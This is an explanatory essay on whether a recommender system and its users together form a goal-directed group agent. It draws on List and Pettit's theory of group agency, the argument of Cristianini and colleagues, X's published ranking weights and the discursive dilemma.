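# Can recommender systems and their users form a goal-directed group agent?

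## Group agents and recommender systems

A group agent is an organised group that is itself an agent, with beliefs and goals beyond those of its members. Companies, courts and states are the standard examples. A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, such as the videos on YouTube's home page or the posts in an Instagram feed. The software learns from what users do, and users react to what it shows them, in a loop that runs for billions of people every day. Together, the software and its users may form a group agent with a goal of its own, or they may be only a very large process with regular effects. Deciding between these requires a definition of agency, which is a subject for philosophy, and some knowledge of how recommender systems work, which comes from computer science.

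### The three conditions of agency

Much of the current debate goes back to *Group Agency* (2011), a book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List restates their definition of an agent as something that has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. His example is a person who goes to the kitchen for tea because they want some and believe there is some there. The trip wouldn't make sense if either the belief or the desire were missing. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that the 2011 book treats these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. In 2021, List writes slightly more cautiously of "at least three conditions".

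These conditions require neither a brain nor consciousness. List and Pettit illustrate this with a simple robot, an example Strohmaier (2019) retells in *Two theories of group agency*. The robot moves among some cylinders and sets upright any it finds lying down. An observer who suspects that this is its goal can test this by knocking a cylinder over, and the robot will put it back up. Each condition corresponds to part of the machine. Sensors register which cylinders are lying down, part of the control program marks "upright" as the state to bring about, and wheels and a gripper let the robot act. The evidence for a goal is persuasive because the robot reaches the same end by different routes, adjusting to whether the cylinder is near or far, to the left or the right. A marble in a bowl also ends up in the same place every time, but it has no state that registers its position and cannot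 get around an obstacle.

The three conditions are easy to meet. They don't require what Pettit calls conversability, and the robot lacks it, since it cannot state its goal or defend it when challenged.

List and Pettit also require an agent to meet standards of rationality at least most of the time. Its attitudes must fit the facts, so a robot that registers standing cylinders as fallen fails this standard. Its attitudes must also fit one another. The robot must not register one cylinder as both standing and fallen, or aim at two outcomes that exclude each other. Finally, its actions must fit its attitudes, so when the robot registers a fallen cylinder, it should go and lift it. If a system broke these standards all the time, nobody would have a reason to attribute attitudes to it.

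An agent's attitudes become harder to fit together as the agent gets more complicated. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both the food and the good opinion of friends. Someone who pursued one of these goals at one moment and undermined it the next, with no stable sense of how much each mattered, would do badly at both. Shea concludes that mechanisms for keeping goals coherent are part of what makes a system an agent, and that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to design or train these mechanisms into them.

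### What separates a group agent from a crowd

A collection of agents is not necessarily an agent itself. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, where attributing a common belief or goal to them explains nothing more about them. Cooperation is not enough either. When workers strike, or villagers together provide a public good, they may share intentions and achieve what none of them could alone, but the agents are still the individuals. Strangers on a beach who form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer are not a group agent either. They act jointly, but once the swimmer is ashore, no lasting group remains that could form a view about the next swimmer.

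In *Groups as Agents* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen wrote about more durable groups. According to Ritchie's 2016 review of the book, these groups have a structure and a way of making decisions, and they survive changes of membership. A court, for example, can replace all its judges over thirty years and still treat its old rulings as its own. The group's attitudes depend on its members (philosophers call this supervenience), but the members need not agree. List allows for deep conflict and even power struggles inside a group agent, as long as an observer still has to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does as a whole.

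List's argument that group agency is more than a figure of speech depends on that proviso. He argues that social scientists cannot do without attributing intentions to groups, even though "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for the intentions of managers and shareholders. Economists model a firm as one rational actor, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we must attribute a property to something in our best available theories to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has the property, as we do for believing in gravity.

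The argument supports treating a collective as an agent only if it behaves in ways that an account of its individual members and mechanisms would miss. A video feed that keeps millions of people up too late does not yet meet this condition, since individual habits and a formula for ranking videos might fully explain the effect.

### Interpretivism and realism

Philosophers also disagree about what would make the attribution true. Daniel Dennett proposed predictive success as the test. To adopt what he called the intentional stance towards a thing is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict its behaviour on that basis. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and no further fact is needed to make it one. A volcano doesn't qualify, because physics predicts its behaviour better. Tollefsen extends this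 view, called interpretivism, to groups. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen argues that organisations have a rational point of view from which they deliberate, which makes them interpretable and therefore agents.

One problem is that interpreters make mistakes, and two of them may interpret the same company differently. Ritchie's example is whether Ford believes it should lower the price of its SUVs. The answer should not depend on who is asking. The usual solution is to appeal to an idealised interpreter who knows everything about the entity's behaviour and can process it all.

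List prefers realism, the view that an agent is whatever actually satisfies the three conditions. Successfully interpreting something as an agent is good evidence that it satisfies them, but does not make it an agent. This position is stronger than the one in the 2011 book, where, as Strohmaier shows, List and Pettit endorsed Dennett's stance and ascribed attitudes based on performance rather than inner make-up. Strohmaier also argues for looking inside the group. If two distinct groups always have the same members, their outward behaviour overlaps, so an observer has trouble telling which group holds which intention. The members know because they took part in the decisions.

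The choice between these views matters a great deal for a platform. It is easy to find behaviour on a platform that looks purposeful from outside, but a realist will also want to know which states in the software or in the users are representations and which set the goal. It is also not obvious what counts as outside the group. Strohmaier proposes that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something external to the group. If users are members, then one user watching another user's video, in an order the software chose, is an internal event, closer to the group's thinking than to its acting. An interpretivist would then have to look at how users act on the rest of the world, such as by buying from advertisers.

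### How a recommender system works

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that selects which items from a large set to show a user. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides this process into four stages. Moderation removes items that violate the platform's policies. Candidate generation uses a quick, rough method to narrow the remaining items, sometimes billions, to a small pool. Ranking scores each candidate for the particular user and context. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for example to keep a single source from filling the screen.

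The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed, in which one can follow the stages. Its engineers announced the release on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) issued a fuller version on 15 May. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches that user's recent likes, replies and other actions. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and it searches all other posts for likely matches. For that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. Then a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each post, from liking it to reporting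 it. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × probability of action *i*)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

Publishing the code of such a system reveals only part of how it works. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann calls the release less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions of the code openly contained special treatment of Elon Musk's posts. Now a trained model selects the posts, and readers of the code can't see what it favours because that is encoded in the numbers it learned. This is a problem for a realist, who wants to inspect those inner states.

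The weights determine the ranking objective, the quantity that engineers build or train the system to increase. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues with a weight of 1 for a like, 3 for a comment, 10 for a share and 4 for expected viewing time. With these weights, a one-in-fifty chance of a share adds as much to an item's score as a one-in-five chance of a like. The formula also subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait, and makes smaller deductions for low-quality news and fake accounts. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

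The software logs how the user responds to the feed, including when they scroll past a post. This log becomes part of the user's history, which changes their next feed. Engineers also pool the logs of all users to retrain the model, which changes its predictions for everyone. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), calls this behavioural record the fuel of the recommendation engine. The system also recommends some unfamiliar kinds of posts to collect data on whether the user likes them, a practice for which TikTok is notable.

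### Why platforms measure engagement

The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) distinguishes explicit signals, such as ratings, likes and searches, from implicit ones, such as how long a person watches a video and what the person ignores. Users give implicit feedback without effort, so it is far more plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

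The log of a user's behavior is also hard to interpret. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The log would be the same whether the user enjoys such videos and wants more of them, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it and watched anyway, or was listening to a spouse and never looked at the screen.

Platforms still rely on such signals because, as Narayanan explains, their broader aims cannot guide individual recommendations. A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users who return, and perhaps some civic good, but nobody can trace how showing one person one video rather than another affects revenue a year later. Engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, can be measured almost at once for every item. Companies use it as a proxy for what they want, and change the measure when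 it works badly. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails; it then switched to expected watch time.

Recommender systems predict what individual users will engage with less accurately than their reputation suggests. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5 in 100. The systems are much better at predicting what will appeal to a large audience or a particular niche. If a recommender system represents anything about people, it therefore represents groups better than individuals.

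### Four candidates for agency

"YouTube wants people to keep watching" could be a claim about any of four things.

One candidate for the agent is the software alone. A recommender system has states that encode predictions about users, an objective in its weights, and an output that depends on both, so it at least partly resembles the robot with the cylinders. List suggests that AI systems with limited capacities may be better viewed as advanced tools. If the software is an agent, it is an artificial agent and not a group.

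The operating company, which owns and runs the recommender system, is a far less controversial example of a group agent. List and Pettit developed their theory for organizations of this sort. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, such companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because they can sell this attention to advertisers. The company's members include its staff and directors but not its users.

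The disputed candidate is the software together with its users but without the company, or "the collective" for short. Its defenders regard it as a social machine, a system in which people and software perform parts of one task through a standard interface. List's theory leaves room for such a mixture because it allows agency to run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and List expects new technology to blur the boundaries. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a platform's negativity comes from its users or its algorithm, because it comes from both. But a system can produce a joint effect without having goals. Road traffic, Narayanan's own example of a complex system, has no goals, yet a new road can slow everybody down.

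The last candidate is a larger agent made up of the company, the software and the users. Whether the company counts as part of the agent changes how we describe events such as YouTube's switch to watch time. If the agent is the collective of software and users, the company replaced the agent's goal from outside. If the agent includes the company, it revised its own goal. If the company is the only agent, no goal need have changed, because the company wanted revenue before and after the switch and found a better way to measure what brought it in.

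## The argument that a recommender system and its users are one agent

In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) make the most direct case for a group agent. They argue that YouTube's recommendation algorithm and its viewers together form an autonomous agent with a goal. In their view, its intelligence lies in the interaction between software and users, not in either alone. As in an ant colony, nobody is in charge, and users can belong to the agent without knowing or wanting to.

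The argument starts with definitions, which contain most of its disputable steps. It continues with a contrast between two kinds of online platform and ends with the claim that recommender systems and their users meet the definitions.

### The definitions

Cristianini and colleagues define an agent as any system that can choose among several actions and whose choice affects at least one thing in its environment. An agent is autonomous if its internal states determine its choices, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with the environment. It is heteronomous if an outside controller chooses its actions. Their example of a heteronomous agent is a bureaucrat who always performs the same steps as directed, regardless of the outcome.

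A goal-driven agent is an autonomous agent whose behaviour an observer can model as choosing actions by expected utility, which is how good each possible outcome is, weighted by how likely the action is to bring it about. The agent need not choose well, but on average it must do better than random at achieving some outcome, which then counts as its goal. It usually also needs to sense its environment, which requires at least one internal variable that tracks something outside the agent and affects its choices.

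These definitions resemble List's three conditions, but they leave out the motivational state. Cristianini and colleagues require only a pattern in the results, so their view is closer to Dennett's than to List's. They support it with a principle from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does", and define an agent's purpose as the net effect of its choices. On eBay, for example, each bidder wants to pay as little as possible and to hide the most they would pay, but the auction still finds the person willing to pay the most. By Beer's principle, that is the system's purpose, even though no bidder wants it.

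The last definition is of a social machine. The interface that connects its human parts doesn't have to be digital, so assembly lines and elections also qualify. Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo's *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a longer preprint of the same argument, also requires the whole to perform a task that no single part could. The 2021 definition drops this requirement.

### Mechanical Turk and the ESP game

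Some social machines are not autonomous. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, thousands of people tag photos or type up handwritten receipts. Customers outside the system specify each task exactly, and the system distributes the tasks and monitors the work. Cristianini and colleagues therefore call Mechanical Turk heteronomous.

On a video platform, by contrast, the company may want more traffic and advertising revenue, but nobody outside the system specifies which video to show to whom. The system works this out from its records, which on YouTube include the videos a person has watched, for how long, and which suggestions they ignored. In this sense the system chooses its own actions. Its users contribute by watching what they like. Their choices stand in for judgments that the software could not make itself, so it can find a video that will hold someone's attention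 without a deep understanding of the subject.

The ESP game shows how people can contribute to a result without aiming at it. Its website pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. Each player types words that might describe it, and they score when their words match. Since they can't communicate, their best strategy is to type the most obvious word, and over many rounds the matches become accurate labels for a large collection of images. The players want to win and may never learn that anybody needs labels. Cristianini and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, although Pettit does not count a market as an agent.

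They also write that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. Each of the 2,500 pairs would have to agree on nearly four labels a minute, day and night, to reach that total, so the figure must be a projection from the speed of play rather than a count. The example doesn't depend on the figure, because even a small version of the game would turn the players' pursuit of points into labels.

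Users of a recommender system only have to keep choosing, whereas players of the ESP game have to guess what someone else will do. For the system to do better than random, users' choices must affect what it does next, which happens through a feedback loop.

### The feedback loop

The loop passes through the scoring formula, the weighted sum of predicted probabilities by which X and other platforms rank posts.

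Suppose a user has a 0.30 probability of clicking on post A and a 0.02 probability of replying to it. For post B, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. If a click has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, A scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and B scores 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20, so B appears first. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.30, so A appears first, even though the predictions about the user are the same. The probabilities are based on users' behaviour, but the operating company decides how much each kind of behaviour counts.

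Suppose B appears first and the user replies. The reply enters the user's history and later the training data, so similar posts tend to rank higher for this user and for others with similar habits. B's author also sees the reply and may write another post like B.

Post A has fewer chances to attract responses, because users can respond only to posts they see. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, and 35 of them reach the feed. Earlier rankings therefore partly determine the records used to train the ranking. X counteracts this a little by occasionally lifting a post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place, which yields data about posts that users would otherwise rarely see.

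An experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues supports the claim that the ranking shapes later choices. Nature Asia (2026) reports that users assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching other users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on whom they followed, probably because they kept the accounts they had already found. X uses the accounts a user follows to assemble the feed, so users can keep seeing posts from accounts that the ranking encouraged them to follow long before.

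### The weights X has published

X explained the formula in its January and May 2026 releases but didn't publish the weights until 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). X has since revised some of them, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

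| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of likes or reports a post already has. After the August release, people overlooked this and calculated that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to explain the formula, as Antipov reports. They pointed out that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight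 to have any influence. If a viewer has a probability of 0.05 of liking a post and 0.00005 of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

The order of posts depends only on the proportions between the weights. Mick presents the latest change as a heavier penalty for posts that do not interest people. The penalty for "not interested" did grow relative to the weight for copying a link, but it shrank relative to the weight for a like, from 86 times as large in August to 79 times now.

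With the August weights, a reply counts for 5, so post B from the example would outscore post A by 0.58 to 0.22. If B's author and the viewer followed each other, a bonus would raise the weight of a reply to 20 and B's score to 2.08. The software also adjusts scores after the sum, for example by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75.

Cristianini and colleagues write that users have no more control over the whole system than cogs have over a machine. That may be true of the whole system, but the large negative weights give people some control over their own feeds. When Twitter (now X) published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that users could improve their feeds by spending some time telling the system what they didn't want.

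X's published code is good evidence of how the company designs its ranking, but weaker evidence of what any particular user sees. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can check whether it runs the code it publishes.

### What users learn from likes and shares

The argument so far is compatible with users being only the environment that the software adapts to. The case for including them in the agent is stronger if they also adapt to the software, especially if they learn to produce what it favours.

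Two sets of studies suggest that users do learn from social rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander, Schultner and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. It found that a model from reinforcement learning, the theory of how animals and machines learn from rewards, could explain when people posted. They timed their posts as though they were maximising the average rate at which they received likes, allowing for the effort of posting. An online experiment with 176 participants, which imitated a social media platform, confirmed that likes caused changes in behaviour.

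Rewards affect what people post as well as when. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin, Doan and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported the explanation that the feedback caused this increase. People also adjusted to the norms of their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, individual feedback made less difference.

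These studies concern rewards from other people, and the researchers did not vary the ranking. The ranking affects these rewards, because a post that ranks higher reaches more people who might like it. But an author who gets many likes can't tell how many came from the ranking and how many from the quality of the post. If authors learn anything from the ranking in this way, they learn it indirectly and from a noisy signal.

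Some people study the ranking directly. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explains to musicians how video, replies and links affect the promotion of their music on the platform. Mick ends the December thread with long lists of what the algorithm promotes and demotes. Readers of such advice can adapt their posts to the ranking without first having to learn from the likes they receive.

The company adapts in turn. Its formula gives replies a large weight, and starting an argument is one way to get them. In August 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reported that, according to a study, X drives engagement by making users fight in the replies. In November, according to Mick, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post labeled as fishing for replies gets no points for its predicted replies.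 With such a label and the August weights, post B would lose the 0.50 it gets from replies and fall behind post A. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the labels already affect the ranking, though everything except the last switch was on.

The loop on X therefore has three parties. Users respond to the ranking, the software responds to users, and the company changes the rules when it dislikes the result. Cristianini and colleagues focus on the users and the software, and say less about what the company does once the system is running.

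### How much the definitions admit

The argument defines agency very broadly. The preprint lists cells, plants, thermostats, satnavs and automatic doors as autonomous agents, while an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions is heteronomous because the instructions come from somebody else. A thermostat counts as autonomous because it switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, so its own state determines what it does. This use of "autonomous" is consistent, but it means that a platform could be an autonomous agent without having anything like a mind of its own.

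List and Pettit count their robot with its cylinders as an agent, though it is hardly more complicated than a thermostat, so simplicity is not a decisive objection. A more serious problem is that the definition of a goal-driven agent only requires doing better than random at *some* outcome. A video platform does better than random at keeping people watching, but also at delaying their sleep and draining their phone batteries. Nothing in the definition makes the first a goal and the others side effects. Beer's principle doesn't help, because all three are things the system does.

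Supporters could answer that the scoring formula contains weights for watching and none for flat batteries. This is a sensible way to tell the goal from a side effect, but it relies on the system's inner workings, and therefore on something like List's motivational states. The weights are also part of the software, so they are a reason to think that the software is goal-driven. Supporters would still have to explain why the users are part of the agent.

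The definitions don't settle whether users are part of the agent or part of its environment. The software's internal states determine its recommendations in a way that depends on past interactions with its environment, and that environment could simply be the users. Cristianini and colleagues sometimes describe the system this way, as when they write of it steering a user towards certain content. They include users in the agent because the machine could not do its job without users' choices. That doesn't show that users are part of the agent, since a thermostat can't do its job without a room, and the room is not part of the thermostat.

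A better reason to treat the system and its users as one agent is that the users learn too. A recommender system can only choose among the posts that exist. If users discover what gets a response and write more of it, they help find engaging material, and an account of the software alone would leave that out. But this doesn't show that they and the system are one agent. Flowers and bees have adapted to each other for millions of years, to the benefit of both, but few people would call them a single agent. A software agent and millions of human agents could adapt to each other in the same way while remaining separate.

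If the users are part of the agent, engagement would be an internal state of that agent, like an animal's body temperature, rather than an effect on the outside world. Cristianini and colleagues count keeping an internal state stable as pursuing a goal, so maintaining engagement could be the agent's goal. They also note that a recommender system must perform well to keep attracting the users it depends on, and so comes close to what biologists call autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts. On this view, the collective's goal would be to keep itself going. However, a platform recruits people who exist independently of it and may belong to several other platforms, whereas a cell makes its own proteins.

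### Where the goal comes from

Cristianini and colleagues give two different accounts of the goal's origin. When they describe recommender systems, they write that the system pursues an "externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue, and chooses its own way to reach it. In their conclusion, they write that such agents have goals that their designers did not intend and their participants do not share. On this account, the goals emerge from the system as a whole and may drift as new people join.

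A lot of evidence supports the first account. The company decides what counts as success, and it keeps revising that decision. According to Mick, X changed the weight of "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. In July, X changed the order in which replies appear (Moon, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that the company would consider code changes proposed by the public, but the company would still choose which to accept.

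An agent can have a goal that it did not choose. Cristianini and colleagues give the example of American eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea. No eel chose that destination, but each finds its own way there. An employee who works hard on a project that a manager chose is also still an agent. So if the company running the recommender system sets the goal, the system and its users together could still be a goal-driven agent in Cristianini and colleagues' sense, with a goal that the users do not share.

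However, the company already has this goal. It wants engagement and builds software to increase it, and users respond. We can describe all of this with one group agent, the company, and one tool, its software. Adding the collective as a second agent with the same goal explains nothing further about why the feed looks as it does.

The collective has a goal of its own only if the second account is right, in which the goal emerges from the interaction. But the main examples support the first. The designers of the ESP game wanted labels for images, and von Ahn and Dabbish titled their paper on it *Labeling images with a computer game*. Designers of eBay's auctions use game theory to make selfish bidders produce a chosen result. YouTube's engineers chose watch time as the goal. In each case somebody outside the system has the goal, though the participants may not know or share it.

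Cristianini and colleagues do give one reason to believe in emergence. Apart from special cases such as auctions, nobody has a general method for turning a desired system-wide result into rules for individual participants. A company can therefore set a ranking objective and get results it did not want, such as echo chambers or sudden bubbles of popularity. It is plausible that such results often surprise platform owners. But a system can miss the goal its designers gave it without pursuing a different one.

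The second account needs evidence of an outcome that the collective keeps reaching even when the company tries to prevent it. X's labels for posts that fish for replies offer a chance to look for one. If the labels take effect and arguments in the replies become rarer, the old weights were probably responsible for them. But if people find provocations that escape the labels, other users reward them with attention, and the ranking model learns to promote the new kind of post, the collective will have found another way to produce the result that the company tried to remove, much as the robot rights a cylinder after someone knocks it over. The lasting effect that Gauthier and colleagues found on X is weaker evidence, because the users in their experiment may have just kept following the same accounts.

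## Who belongs to the collective and how its attitudes depend on them

Even a goal that emerges from the interaction between software and users could not have been different if every user, every line of code and every decision by the operating company had been the same. This kind of dependence is called supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, a choir's chord supervenes on the notes its singers sing, because the chord can't change unless at least one singer changes note, although two singers could swap notes without changing the chord.

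In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) hold that a group's capacity to act as an individual does must supervene on the contributions of its members. Otherwise, a company could change its mind while everyone in it, and everything they did, stayed the same, which would make group agency mysterious.

The requirement also seems to make group agents redundant. If the members' contributions determine everything about the group, it is unclear why we need to talk about the group's own beliefs and goals. List and Pettit base their reply on a puzzle about voting.

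### The discursive dilemma

Three people vote on two claims, p and q, and on whether both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Voter 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Voter 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells one of their examples, in which p is the claim that a valid contract existed and q is the claim that the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both claims are true. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each claim and draw the conclusion from the results.

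A group that votes on each premise and follows the result can even adopt a plan that none of its members supports. For example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group would approve the sacrifice.

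Groups can also run into the problem over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no rule, majority voting or any other, can avoid the problem if it meets three modest conditions.

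The theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge a set of claims that includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". A judgment is a plain yes or no, without degrees of confidence. Each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any claim in the set that follows from those they accept). A rule takes everyone's judgments and returns one set of judgments for the group. The conditions on the rule are:

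- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed sets of judgments that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if the members trade their sets of judgments with one another, so nobody's judgments have special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim and every combination of judgments.

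According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies all three conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The three voters in the table show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat claims alike if the same number of people accept them. Two voters accept each of p, q and the negation of "p and q", so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which the group has also rejected. This argument does not depend on majority voting, and with a suitable combination of votes it works for any group of two or more people.

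Real groups cope by relaxing one of the conditions. Some rely on their members having reasonably well-aligned views. If the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, majority voting in an odd-numbered group reproduces the middle member's judgments. Other groups let a chairperson decide, which violates anonymity, or vote only on the premises, which violates systematicity.

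A group can also avoid contradicting itself by leaving some matters undecided. If it votes on *k* claims, counting each claim and its negation as one, it will never contradict itself as long as it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. In the table *k* is 3, so more than two thirds of the members, which here means all three, must accept a claim. They don't all agree on any of the claims, so the group would have no view on any of them.

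### Why the members' judgments matter as a whole

When a court votes on premises, its verdict depends on what the judges think about the premises, not on what they think about the verdict. One of the three voters in the table accepts "p and q". The same is true of a second group of three, in which one person accepts both p and q and the other two reject both. But if each group votes on the premises, the group in the table accepts "p and q" and the second group rejects it.

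List and Pettit conclude that for a rational group, supervenience must generally be "setwise" and not "proposition-wise". We can work out what the group thinks about a claim if we know the group's procedure and everything the members think about all the related claims, but knowing only what they think about that claim is generally not enough. List uses this result to show that a group's attitudes can supervene on its members' attitudes, or depend entirely on them, without being reducible to them.

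The philosopher Brian Flanagan instead argues, in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), that group intentions follow a rule but are not always rational. A person can tell us what they intend, so we don't need to know what is happening in their brain. According to Flanagan, a group has no such first-person access to its attitudes, so we can identify them only by applying a rule, such as majority, to the attitudes of its members. The rules people actually use for this do not guarantee rational results.

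The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes another objection. If a group is consistent only because each member wants it to be, the members' own intentions explain its consistency, and we don't need to posit a group mind. For example, the three employees may all oppose the pay sacrifice but still want the group to stick to its reasoning.

This objection matters less for a platform, because users do not try to keep the collective consistent. But for the same reason, the collective lacks an argument that supports ordinary groups. *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* (Roth 2014) suggests that the best case for group minds may come from the members' own point of view. Members of a political party have to make its policies cohere if they want to achieve anything together, whatever social scientists say about parties. Users of a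 feed have no joint policies to reconcile, so if the collective's attitudes cohere, that is mostly because of the software and the company's engineers.

### A ranking that no user endorses

A recommender system can also produce a ranking that every user rejects. Suppose three users each judge, on reflection, that item A is better than item B. B has a more enticing title, so each user clicks on B with a probability of 0.4 and on A with a probability of 0.3. If the system shows each item to each user a hundred times, B gets 120 clicks on average and A gets 90. A ranking based on clicks then puts B first for all three users.

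The theorem does not apply to this case, although it resembles the employees' pay sacrifice. The theorem is about combining individual judgments into collective ones, while the inputs here are behaviour, and a 0.4 probability of clicking is not a yes or a no. The output is also consistent, since sorting items by a single number can't put A both above and below B. The same thing would happen with only one user, whereas a single consistent voter can't face a discursive dilemma. B comes first because the system ranks items by predicted clicks, and the users' judgments are about something else. How often clicks and judgments diverge on real platforms is a separate empirical question.

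In this example, the ranking supervenes on the users' behaviour, and their judgments affect it only when they affect that behaviour. If all three users decided that B was better but went on clicking as before, the order would not change. It would change if they clicked more on A without changing their minds. Dependence on behaviour may still satisfy List and Pettit's requirement, which is about members' contributions in general. But a click on B doesn't answer the question of whether B is better than A, whereas a judge's vote does answer the question the court has to decide.

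In this example, the order depends on the users' clicks item by item. A real feed depends on their behaviour more as a whole, because the software uses a user's history with other posts, along with other users' histories, to predict how that user will respond to an unseen post. The dependence is therefore setwise in a loose sense, but the system uses other data because it has none about this user and this post, whereas a court that votes on premises departs from claim-by-claim voting to stay consistent.

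### What else the ranking depends on

We can find everything a feed supervenes on by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the feed could change. Users' behaviour clearly belongs on the list. So do the numbers the prediction model has learned, since a model trained on last year's logs would make different predictions about the same user. The list also includes the weights in the scoring formula and the rest of the code, including its filters.

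The company's decisions are a harder case. They affect the feed by changing the code, the weights or the model. Once these and the users' behaviour are fixed, the company's decisions cannot change the feed a user sees at that moment. For a single feed, then, the decisions cause the facts in the base but are not part of it.

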